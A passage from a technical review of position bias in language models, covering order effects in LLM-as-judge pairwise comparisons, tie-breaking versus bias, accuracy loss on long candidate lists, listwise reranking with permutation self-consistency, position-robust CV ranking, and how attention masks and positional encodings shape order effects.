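Padolsey does not give the number of trials or separate results for each model. Distinguishing a 5-point difference from chance would take roughly 700 independent verdicts for each version of the prompt. The result justifies testing such an instruction before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that the instruction generally makes the bias worse. In the rubric experiments described earlier, a similar instruction had almost no effect.

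Changes in wording that have nothing to do with bias can also alter verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two judges on ten questions using two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority winner changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 cases. A judge's bias may therefore differ from one prompt to another. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to a software package for pairwise judging, recommends running the swap test separately for each combination of prompt, model and reasoning setting.

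### What a fixed order does to a win rate

Suppose an evaluator always shows system X first and system Y second. X wins the pairs that it would win in both orders, plus all the pairs in which the first slot wins both times. Write a for the share of pairs that X wins in both orders, f for the share in which the first slot wins twice, and s for the share in which the second slot does. If the judge has to name a winner, then

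X always first: a + f

X always second: a + s

Both orders equally often: a + (f + s)/2

Showing X always first instead of always second changes its win rate by f − s, the net primacy. A fixed order shifts the win rate by half that amount from its value in a balanced design. The table shows this shift for two systems that would each win 50% in a balanced design.

| Judge and task | Net primacy | Win rate if always first | Win rate if always second |
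|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | +0.12 | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DevBench | +0.03 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, summaries | −0.03 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries | −0.25 | 38% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, DevBench | −0.75 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summaries | −0.79 | 10% | 90% |

The rows for summaries assume that the *BayesJudge* counts come from its 1,000-pair sample, and they leave out changes between a winner and a tie. Shi and colleagues count such changes as full flips, so the table may overstate the effect on whichever of their benchmarks allowed ties.

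Showing two systems' answers in a fixed order can reverse their ranking if the better system's lead is smaller than the judge's net lean toward one position. With GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a system that wins 55% to 45% in a balanced design would fall to 49% if its answer were always shown second. A system that led by more than 12 points in the balanced design would still win.

This calculation uses averages over many pairs, but the effect on a single pair depends on how strongly the judge prefers one answer. The order term from *BayesJudge* gives an estimate of this effect. If GPT-4o-mini would prefer a summary 60% of the time without any order effect, that summary has a 32% chance of winning when it comes first and an 82% chance when it comes second. If the judge would otherwise prefer the summary 95% of the time, the chances are 86% and 98%.

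## Close calls: bias or tie-breaking

If a judge has to choose between two identical answers, its verdict must depend on something other than their content, such as position, label or a random draw. A judge that picks the first answer has made no error about quality, because the two are equal in quality.

A judge that always picks the first of two identical answers would have a flip rate of 100% on a swap test, the worst possible score. Yet if an evaluator shows every pair in both orders, each answer wins half the time, as it would with a coin toss. Always picking the first answer skews the results only when the order is fixed.

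Real answers are rarely identical, but many are close. This suggests an argument that position bias is mostly harmless tie-breaking. It has three premises:

1. Flips are concentrated on pairs in which the candidates are nearly equal.
2. The model has no real preference between those candidates.
3. Averaging over both orders turns such choices into an even split, which correctly represents the lack of preference.

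If all three are true, a high flip rate is mainly due to the test pairs, and order sensitivity is a minor problem for an evaluation that uses both orders.

### More uncertainty, larger order effects

Shi and colleagues found that judges were less consistent when the quality gap was small, but part of that result follows from how they measured the gap. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, avoid this problem by controlling the difficulty. They gave five models 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions, each with two answers to choose from. In the easiest version, the model saw the passage, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The next version left out the passage. In the hardest, neither answer had anything to do with the question.

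They also used two sets of English texts. WebGPT contains pairs of answers that human raters scored differently. Winning Arguments contains pairs of Reddit replies, only one of which changed the original poster's mind. The models were given the replies without the original post.

The table shows how much more often a model chose the correct or preferred answer when it came first than when it came second, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model leaned towards the second answer. In the hardest version, which has no correct answer, the figures are for one of the two unrelated answers.

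| Model | With passage | Without passage | Unrelated answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

For every model, the effect was larger without the passage and larger still when both answers were unrelated. The average rose from 3 to 15 to 35 points. Labruna and colleagues call this growth exponential, but three levels of difficulty with no numerical scale can't establish a rate. Invalid answers also make some figures less reliable. Without the passage, Llama gave 2,026 invalid answers when the wrong answer came first and 507 when the correct one did.

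These results are good evidence that order matters more when a model is unsure, but a model can be unsure about candidates that are far from equal. Without the passage, one answer is still right and the other wrong, though the model may be unable to tell which. On WebGPT, Llama chose the answer that people preferred 84% of the time when it came first and 37% when it came second. Llama's failure to choose consistently doesn't make those pairs ties.

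The direction of the bias doesn't seem to follow a fixed tie-breaking rule either. Phi-4 leaned towards the first of two unrelated answers but strongly towards the second of two arguments. All five models favoured the second argument. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online debates that later replies often rebut or improve on earlier ones. If so, the models were mistakenly using order as evidence here rather than choosing arbitrarily.

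*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found position bias concentrated on choices between options that were close in utility, meaning that the model valued them about equally. But we should expect this pattern from any position bias, even a very harmful one. In the paired-comparison model described earlier, a swap under greedy decoding changes the winner whenever the difference in strength is smaller than the size of the order term g. Flips therefore always occur on the closer pairs, and what matters is how large the difference can be before a swap no longer changes the winner.

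For a pure tie-breaker, g is almost zero. In *BayesJudge*, the estimated β for Claude Haiku 4.5 judging news summaries is −2.35, which gives a g of −4.7. That is enough to overturn the judge's preference even for a summary that would otherwise have a 98% chance of winning, so most of this judge's flips can't plausibly come from ties.

### Order effects as a sign of indifference

*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives the most direct defence of the tie-breaking view. It estimates what models value by asking them which of two outcomes they prefer, such as receiving money or a pet parrot. On certain pairs, some models gave the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever order the outcomes were listed in. The paper interprets this as a learned way to express indifference when they have to choose.

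In its main example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car. The model answered "A" in both orders, so its choice changed when the options were swapped. When the money was raised to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. The model clearly responds to the amounts, and order determines its choice only somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

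The second piece of evidence comes from fitting utilities to many such choices. The paper gives each outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ², and models the probability that x beats y as

P(x beats y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time once the two orders are combined, and a probability of one half means that the two average utilities are equal. Across a wide range of models, combining the orders this way made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices that the researchers had held back.

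Both results are also consistent with an ordinary bias. A large enough difference in value would override even a fixed preference for "A", as in the car example. Combining the orders would cancel much of that preference, so the fit should improve whether or not the model is indifferent.

The three published amounts in the car example are compatible with both tie-breaking and bias, and testing more amounts would help distinguish them. If order decided the choice at every amount from $2,900 to $3,100, that would look like tie-breaking. If order decided it at every amount from $1,500 to $9,000, the model could hardly be indifferent between the car and the money each time, because it would then value $1,500 and $9,000 equally.

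Another way to test for indifference is to offer it as an answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, and they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Forced choices can therefore hide a lot of neutrality, although "depends" may mean that the question needs more detail, not that the options are equal.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. The model consistently valued them equally when the scale included a neutral option, but its answers produced a ranking of countries when that option was removed. *Utility Engineering* also found a ranking, even though it averaged over both orders, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If GPT-4o's neutral answers reflect real indifference, averaging failed to recover it.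 If they are only a learned response to a sensitive subject, offering "equal" is not a reliable test of indifference.

### Summaries of equal length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the source of the 24% to 53% flip rates mentioned earlier, studied close calls in more detail. Zarei and colleagues had four open models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, then had four judges compare every pair of summaries in both orders. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons. After the models revised their drafts to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary won 57%, and position replaced length as the main problem.

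Each judge saw the article either before or after the two summaries. The table shows the percentage of the 1,200 pairs with each outcome. The last column comes from a separate run in which the judge could answer "equal". It includes only full reversals, where the same slot won in both orders.

| Judge | Article | Flip rate | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Reversals with "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
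| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 28.0 | 10.7 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 45.9 | 10.2 | 35.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 27.1 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 48.6 | 8.4 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Before | 25.2 | 19.3 | 5.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | After | 23.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Before | 53.2 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | After | 32.7 | 7.2 | 25.5 | 30.8 |

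In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, which is the first slot when the article comes before the summaries and the second when it comes after. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B with the article last, has a difference of only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The effect is clearest for DeepSeek V3.1, where moving the article turned a strong preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. A tie-breaking rule such as "pick the first" would not depend on where the article is.

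Random variation between runs explains little of this for two of the judges. With the article last, rerunning identical forced-choice prompts changed 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 4.1% of DeepSeek V3.1's. It changed 12.8% of GPT-5-mini's and 14.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's, so more than half of GPT-OSS-120B's flips after a swap may be noise. GPT-OSS-120B seems to be inconsistent on close pairs, whereas GPT-4o-mini gives almost the same verdicts on every run but reverses nearly half of them after a swap.

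If flips came from ties, the flipped pairs should contain unusually similar summaries. The researchers compared the summaries' embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Average similarity was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for stable ones, a negligible difference. A second measure, based on who does what to whom in each sentence, gave 0.375 and 0.371. All the summaries were similar to begin with, which limits what this test can show. Similarity is also a poor guide to equal quality, because one wrong number can spoil a summary. Still, embedding similarity can detect some ties, since it averaged 0.893 for pairs that judges called equal in both orders and 0.865 for pairs in which they named a winner both times.

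The researchers conclude that position acts as a fallback. Two summaries of the same article with the same length differ little in quality, so a model forced to choose between them can do so by position. On this view, any pair in the set might flip, so the flipped pairs need not differ noticeably from the rest.

Tests with an "equal" option only partly support the tie-breaking explanation. If judges reversed their choices because they had no preference, most reversals should disappear once they can call a tie. Reversals fell by a quarter to a half for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, but barely fell for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek V3.1 chose "equal" for only one pair out of 2,400, and in only one order, yet adding the option to its prompt raised its reversals from 53.2% to 69.8% when the article came first. Overall disagreement, which also counts pairs called equal in only one order, rose in six of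 the eight settings.

How often a judge calls a tie also depends on its settings. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120B answered "equal" 12.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort, in one run of each. A verdict other than "equal" is therefore weak evidence that the judge detected a difference.

The researchers got better results by combining the option with what they call reflection. The judge first analysed each summary on its own, then compared the two on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and could answer "equal" on each. The combination reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% across the eight settings.

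That reduction is measured against judging each criterion without reflection or an "equal" option, which was often worse than asking for one overall verdict. This baseline gave GPT-4o-mini flip rates of 74% and 82%. Compared with the ordinary flip rates in the table, the combined method's rates were 21% to 66% lower in seven settings. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, the rate rose from 28% to 36%. The comparison is rough because the ordinary rates are for overall verdicts and the combined method's rates are for verdicts on single criteria.

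Allowing "equal" verdicts made the judgements more stable, but the same summary then won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, compared with 47% to 76% under ordinary forced choice. Between half and two thirds of comparisons were judged "equal" in both orders. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether those were real ties or differences that the judges missed.

The remaining disagreement is hard to explain as tie-breaking. It was highest for informativeness, with a median of 43%, and lowest for fluency, with 4%. Summaries of equal length can read equally well while including different facts, so they are most likely to differ in informativeness. For fluency, judges mostly answered "equal" in both orders. With the article last, GPT-5-mini fully reversed its verdict on informativeness in 20% of pairs and on fluency in none. It could answer "equal", and did so for fluency,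 but position still determined which summary it chose when the summaries differed in content.

### A sound experiment and a flawed one

The tie-breaking argument is easier to test on pairs with a known difference in quality. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,858 such pairs, built from published machine learning papers. Each pair contains a description of a real experiment and a copy with one planted flaw, such as a comparison that gives one method more tuning than its rival. The typical description is about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. Models were shown the two texts in both orders and had to choose the sounder design each time.

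Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but chose the original in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in just one order, it was often the one with the original first, so the model had picked the first design both times.

The researchers then checked whether these half-successes were lucky guesses. They took the order in which the model was right and had another model compare the first model's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. The table gives the results for five of the 19 models. The flip rate is the number of pairs that a model got right in exactly one order, divided by 1,858.

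| Model | Flip rate | Reasoning named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 92.0% |

Across all 19 models, in 85.5% of cases a model's reasoning included the exact flaw and why it was a flaw, but the same model preferred the flawed design when the order was reversed. In one example, a model called the exclusion of certain failures from a win rate a "red flag" when the original came first, and praised the same exclusion when the original came second.

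This check isn't decisive, because the two designs differ by only a few words. Almost any justification has to discuss the planted change, so a model that chose by position could have found the flaw while defending its choice. But the case against tie-breaking doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The planted flaw makes one design worse, so a model that flips has chosen the worse design in one of the two orders.

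However, the labels are imperfect. After graduate-level reviewers checked a sample of pairs, the researchers estimated that 86% of pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Many of the other 14% may be close to true ties. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on every one of these doubtful pairs, its flips on pairs with a real flaw would still amount to about 33% of all pairs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flip on about as many pairs as are doubtful, so in principle all their flips could be close calls. The benchmark also leaves out pairs that a panel of models found easy, so flips should be rarer in an ordinary sample.

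Telling the models that one design contained a flaw made them more accurate on the harder pairs, and naming the type of flaw helped further. The models could therefore tell some of these designs apart when prompted to look for a flaw. Even on comparisons they got right in both orders, several models, especially the Claude Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second.

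### What averaging does to a preference

Averaging over both orders gives an even split when a model is indifferent, but also when position overrides its preference. If a judge would choose answer X 95% of the time without any order effect, and has the g of −4.7 estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, then with random decoding X wins 15% of the time when it comes first and almost always when it comes second, for an average of 57%. With greedy decoding, X always loses when it comes first and always wins when it comes second, so the average is exactly 50%, the same as for a judge with no preference.

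Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in tests of models' values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no rule-governed answer and collected 40 responses per model to each dilemma, 20 with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders, so each option was chosen 50% of the time. On a common index of how firmly a model commits to its choices, this would look like neutrality.

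The researchers call a dilemma locked if the model's most common answer is the same letter in both orders. A model that answered at random would be locked on about 34% of dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 when it had to answer with just a letter under a tight output limit. With reasoning enabled, it was locked on four, and its score on the index rose from 0.06 to 0.63. The index runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for total commitment.

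Reasoning might have created those preferences instead of revealing them, and Won and colleagues do not treat the second set of answers as the model's true values. But the results for Claude Opus 4.8 changed even without reasoning when the researchers switched from a command-line tool to direct access. The share of locked dilemmas fell from 61% to 39%, and the index rose from 0.34 to 0.66. An even split that depends on the software used to reach the model is poor evidence of indifference. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items next to any such index.

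The same compression affects findings about models' preferences. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that models choosing between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, research paper or film tend to prefer the model-written one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed their data, including 27 runs that recorded which position the model chose. Position decided 40% of the items in the median run, and between 8% and 84% across runs. The models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time.

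Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so each item decided by position added one win to each side and pulled the model-written text's overall share of wins towards 50%. Leaving out these items changed that share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42 at most.

Choosing by position can create false differences between judges. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, while the other models chose those same descriptions about 83% of the time. But position decided 72% of Llama's choices and only 26% of theirs. Among the items where order made no difference, Llama favoured its own descriptions 1.9 points more than the others did.

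The main finding still holds after the reanalysis, because compression towards 50% can weaken a preference for model-written text but can't produce one. The overall share correctly measures the strength of that preference if the order-driven choices are true ties, but it is too close to 50% if position overrode real preferences. Leaving out the order-driven choices to correct for this would also remove any real ties and make the preference look stronger than it is. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of every choice so that later analyses can model the compression.

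## Choosing from and ranking long lists

When a prompt lists dozens of candidates, a model can choose wrongly for two reasons. It may miss a relevant passage in the middle of a long text (a retrieval failure), or it may find every candidate but favour some because of their position in the list (a comparison failure).

Models can miss information in the middle of a long input, a retrieval failure known as "lost in the middle" after a 2023 paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues. *Lost in the Middle* tested models on questions accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually did best when that passage came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes scored below the 56.1% it reached with no passages. In a second task, which required no comparison, models had to find one random string among up to 300 and copy the string paired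 with it. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but several other models did worst when the string was in the middle.

Liu and colleagues lengthened the question-answering prompts by adding passages, which also increased the number of competing passages. An experimenter can separate the two effects by adding irrelevant text while keeping the number of competing passages fixed. If accuracy falls with extra competing passages but not with extra irrelevant text, length alone can't explain the fall.

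### Adding text and adding candidates

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, as part of a study of models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. The models had to pick the one correct item from lists of 5 to 160 candidates. The tasks included finding a passage relevant to a question (HotpotQA) and choosing a patient's diagnosis (MIMIC). The table gives percent accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The last column comes from a separate test that added 7,520 tokens of repeated filler but no candidates.

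| Model | 5 candidates | 160 candidates | Change in points | Change with filler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0 | 28.7 | −59.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3 | 62.2 | −33.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3 | 91.2 | −8.1 | 0.0 |

On MIMIC, the same amount of filler lowered accuracy by 3 to 8.5 points. Adding candidates had a much larger effect, lowering Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 85% to 9%.

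The filler test did not cover prompts as long as the longest HotpotQA ones, in which 160 passages take up about 14,400 tokens. In the arXiv classification task, accuracy still fell as the list grew, even though options average 9 tokens and 160 of them total only about 1,400.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, reached a similar conclusion using Korean sentences, one of which contained a spelling or spacing error. On the harder sentences, HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy fell from 92.6% with four options to 21.2% with 100. They also tested eight kinds of padding in the prompts. With 100 options, the accuracy of two Gemini models and A.X-4.0 differed by at most 14 points between the best and worst padding. This comparison would not reveal a loss common to all eight kinds, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with unpadded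 prompts. HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception, with a difference of 47 points on the easier sentences.

However, length alone can lower accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Even when the filler was masked so that the model could not draw on it, 7,500 tokens of it lowered MMLU accuracy by 15.9 points. This failure is separate from any difficulty in finding facts or comparing candidates. The same model lost no accuracy on HotpotQA with a similar amount of filler, so the effect of filler has to be tested on the task in question.

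### Choices move towards the top

In Lin and colleagues' study, the models' choices moved towards the top of the list as it grew, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. With 160 diagnoses, Qwen3-30B made 46% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama 3.1 8B 81%. This shift is evidence of position bias, whereas a fall in accuracy alone could reflect the difficulty of a longer list, which has more wrong candidates, some of them nearly right.

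The candidates were numbered, so the models might have preferred small numbers. To test this, the researchers reversed the numbering, giving the largest numbers to the first candidates. Choices still moved towards the top, so a preference for small numbers can't be the cause.

Only some models show this primacy. When choosing from 100 sentences, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked one of the first ten 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared there, and EXAONE 4.0 did so 31 points more often. The Gemini models were within 3 points of an even spread. A.X-4.0 favored later positions, making 8% of its choices from the first 20 places and 23% from the last 20.

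Stronger models also lose accuracy on long lists. On MIMIC, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The three open models scored between 0% and 9% with 640 candidates. Lin and colleagues do not report which list positions GPT-5.4 chose, so its decline may have nothing to do with order.

### The gold margin and the insertion experiment

To see how the correct answer loses, the researchers scored each candidate by the log-probability of the model answering with its number. The gold margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong candidate:

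gold margin = score(correct) − max score(wrong)

As the number of candidates on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the average margin, adjusted for answer length, fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini. A negative margin means the model prefers a wrong candidate.

The correct answer's score fell sharply while the scores of wrong candidates stayed fairly stable. Lin and colleagues conclude that the main cause is weakening confidence in the correct answer rather than stronger competition. This doesn't follow, because all the candidates share the same total probability, so stronger competition alone can produce this pattern. If a model gives the correct answer a weight of 60, the best wrong one 20 and the rest 20 in total, the correct answer has a probability of 60% and its closest rival 20%. If one candidate with a weight of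 50 and others worth 50 in total are then added, the correct answer drops to 30% and its closest rival, now the first new candidate, has 25%, even though the model's weight for the correct answer hasn't changed.

The insertion experiment tests position more directly. The researchers first showed Llama 3.1 8B a list without the correct answer and noted which wrong candidate it preferred. They then inserted the correct answer at different places in the 80-candidate list. The later they inserted it, the lower its probability and the more often the model still preferred the original wrong candidate. Other models behaved similarly on the arXiv task, although in some the correct answer recovered slightly at the very end of the list.

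The researchers interpret their results to mean that early preferences become hard to overturn. A simpler explanation is that each position has a fixed advantage, which is smaller further down the list. A correct answer placed late would then score lower and lose more often, whether or not the model had formed an early preference. Moving the favourite as well as the correct answer would help distinguish these explanations.

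### Small groups and repeated shuffles

Lin and colleagues tested two remedies. In staged selection, the model picks one candidate from each small group, and the winners go into new groups until one is left. With shuffled repeats, the model chooses from the full list in several random orders, then makes a final choice among the candidates it picked. They report a gain of roughly 20 points for both methods with 160 candidates. Their detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA follow.

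| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled repeats | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Staged selection | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

Shuffled repeats gain 19 points here, and staged selection gains 13.5. The first figure is uncertain because the same appendix reports an average of 54.4% for shuffled repeats over five random seeds, which would be worse than a single pass. The paper does not explain the difference.

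Staged selection can eliminate the correct answer in an early round, and later rounds cannot restore it. The total of 42 calls is consistent with groups of five, which need 32 calls in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. Groups of 10 or 20 did better in a separate test, and groups of 20 would need only nine calls. Asking the model to reason step by step also raised accuracy but barely reduced the preference for early positions.

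### Asking for a whole ranking

Search engines and recommender systems often need to rank items rather than pick one. A fast first stage retrieves perhaps 100 items, and a language model then reranks them. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the query "what are shrews?" and three numbered passages. The first is about cats that hunt shrews, the second describes shrews and the third explains how they find prey. The model should return 2, 3, 1. The model can write out this list, or a program can sort the passages by the probability the model assigns to each number as the next token.

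In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that input order can affect the ranking through the model's architecture and through its training data, in which relevant passages mostly come early. They measured rankings with nDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten. When they fine-tuned a reranker without changing the passage order in the training data, it averaged 50.2 over ten datasets with passages in search-engine order and 40.3 with passages shuffled. After training with each passage in many different positions, it averaged 51.9 in both cases.

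The program around the model can also make the ranking depend on the input order. If the model leaves passages out of its answer, the program commonly appends them in their original order. Long lists are also often ranked in overlapping windows, from the back of the list to the front. With 100 passages, windows of 20 and steps of 10, the last passage must finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the final one, while the first passage is ranked only in that final window.

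Much of this order sensitivity goes unnoticed in ordinary use, because the first retrieval stage already puts likely matches near the top. When *ResRank* (2026) reversed that order, its reranker's average score fell by more than 6 points. A random order gave a score between the two.

Average scores also say little about how much the ranking itself changes. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

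τ = 1 − 2d/(number of pairs)

Here d is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and exact opposites −1. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small models rank 25 films or books presented in 20 random orders. The average τ between the resulting rankings was 0.58 to 0.70, so two rankings disagreed on an average of 15% to 21% of pairs. The rankings came from token probabilities, which do not vary between runs in their set-up, so random variation between runs can't explain the disagreement.

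In that study, Llama 3.2 3B favoured items late in the input, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found for a larger Llama model. One correction method evened out how often items from each input position reached the top five, but the τ between its rankings was below 0.13, far lower than without correction.

### Permutation self-consistency

The early remedy for rankings is permutation self-consistency, which Tang and colleagues introduced. The model ranks the same list in m random orders, and a program then looks for the ranking σ with the fewest disagreements in total:

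minimise d(σ, σ₁) + d(σ, σ₂) + … + d(σ, σₘ)

Suppose three shuffles of the shrew passages produce the rankings 2-3-1, 3-2-1 and 2-1-3. Passage 2 ranks above passage 3 in two of the three, 3 ranks above 1 in two, and 2 ranks above 1 in all three. The central ranking is therefore 2-3-1, which has two pairwise disagreements in total with the three rankings.

Combining the rankings from 20 shuffles of a list raised GPT-4's rank correlation (τ) with the correct order from 0.835 to 0.896 when it sorted arithmetic expressions by value, and GPT-3.5's from 0.640 to 0.752. When GPT-4 reranked 20 passages from a keyword search, its nDCG@10 rose from 60.9 to 64.9 on one test and from 57.8 to 62.5 on another. RankVicuna, a reranker already trained on shuffled lists, gained at most 1.9 points and sometimes lost a little. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20.

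Tang and colleagues prove that the central ranking approaches the true one as shuffles are added, provided that the model always orders some pairs correctly and its errors on the rest are random. Shuffling does not remove an error that the model makes in every order. Some order sensitivity also remains when only a few shuffles are used. Bito and colleagues combined the rankings from three shuffles using a simpler rule that adds up ranks, and two such combined rankings still disagreed on 10% to 14% of pairs.

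### Ranking job candidates

*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) applied list ranking to hiring. Each prompt contained a job posting and 15 CVs labelled A to O. Recruiters had approved one of the CVs for the job, and the other 14 were drawn at random from CVs not matched to the job. Du and Liu moved the approved CV through all 15 positions and kept the others in the same relative order. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the approved CV is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on.

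GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model, did better when the approved CV was near either end of the list than in the middle. ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, ranked the approved CV first 7.9% of the time, barely above the 6.7% expected from guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning on lists of CVs raised this to 70.5% but left the model sensitive to position. Even with the letters shuffled, its mean reciprocal rank differed by 0.208 between the best and worst positions.

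Their own system, L3TR, makes three changes:

- Most of a CV's tokens can draw only on that CV, while the first ten can draw on the rest of the prompt and carry the comparison between candidates.
- The model receives position numbers as if each CV came directly after the job posting, so the last CV is no further from the posting than the first.
- During training, the CVs get random labels from a large set, so the model can't learn to favour particular ones.

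L3TR reduced the variation between positions from 0.208 to 0.014 and ranked the approved CV first 79.5% of the time. The changes depend on one another, since removing only the restriction on what tokens can draw on cut the first-place rate to 52.5%, well below the rate for ordinary fine-tuning.

The labels also mattered. The ordinary fine-tuned model did very well when the approved CV came first and the letters were in order, but first place became one of its weaker positions when the letters were shuffled. Most of the apparent primacy was therefore a preference for the label A. The model also did best with D in fourth place and G in seventh, which suggests that it had learned to associate each letter with its usual place. In Lin and colleagues' results, by contrast, the preference for early candidates persisted when the numbering was reversed.

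Du and Liu also tried using the bias instead of removing it, by first sorting the CVs by similarity to the job posting. This raised the untrained ChatGLM3-6B's mean reciprocal rank from 0.228 to 0.386. But a good candidate whose CV is worded differently from the posting would start lower in the list, and the model's position bias would then put them at a further disadvantage. The test is also easier than a real shortlist, where most of the CVs would suit the job, so the results do not show how well L3TR would rank similarly suitable candidates.

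## Why position matters inside the model

L3TR made the ranking of CVs less sensitive to order by changing which tokens could attend to which others and how the model numbered their positions. Every language model has some rules for both, and some explanations attribute order effects to these rules. Others attribute them to training data, in which the correct answer may have appeared more often under certain letters or in certain positions.

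### How a model reads a list

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and revises these states in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens share information. For each token, attention averages the states of the tokens available to that token, using positive weights that add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that match it better. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's state alone, so an answer can affect a judge's verdict only through the information that has reached that state.

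Under the causal mask, each token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones. If a judge model reads answer X and then answer Y, the states for Y can include information about X, but not the reverse. Swapping the answers changes which one can inform the other, so the model computes different states for both even though their wording is the same. Some methods for removing order effects, such as PINE, therefore change the mask between candidates.

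Positional encoding gives the model more information about where tokens are. ALiBi, one such scheme, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. RoPE, which is more common in recent models, takes the vectors that the model compares and rotates each by an angle that grows with its token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

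A residual connection adds each token's old state to the output of the attention step. The token therefore keeps some of its own information from layer to layer, no matter how much information attention mixes in from other tokens.

### The mask alone favours early tokens

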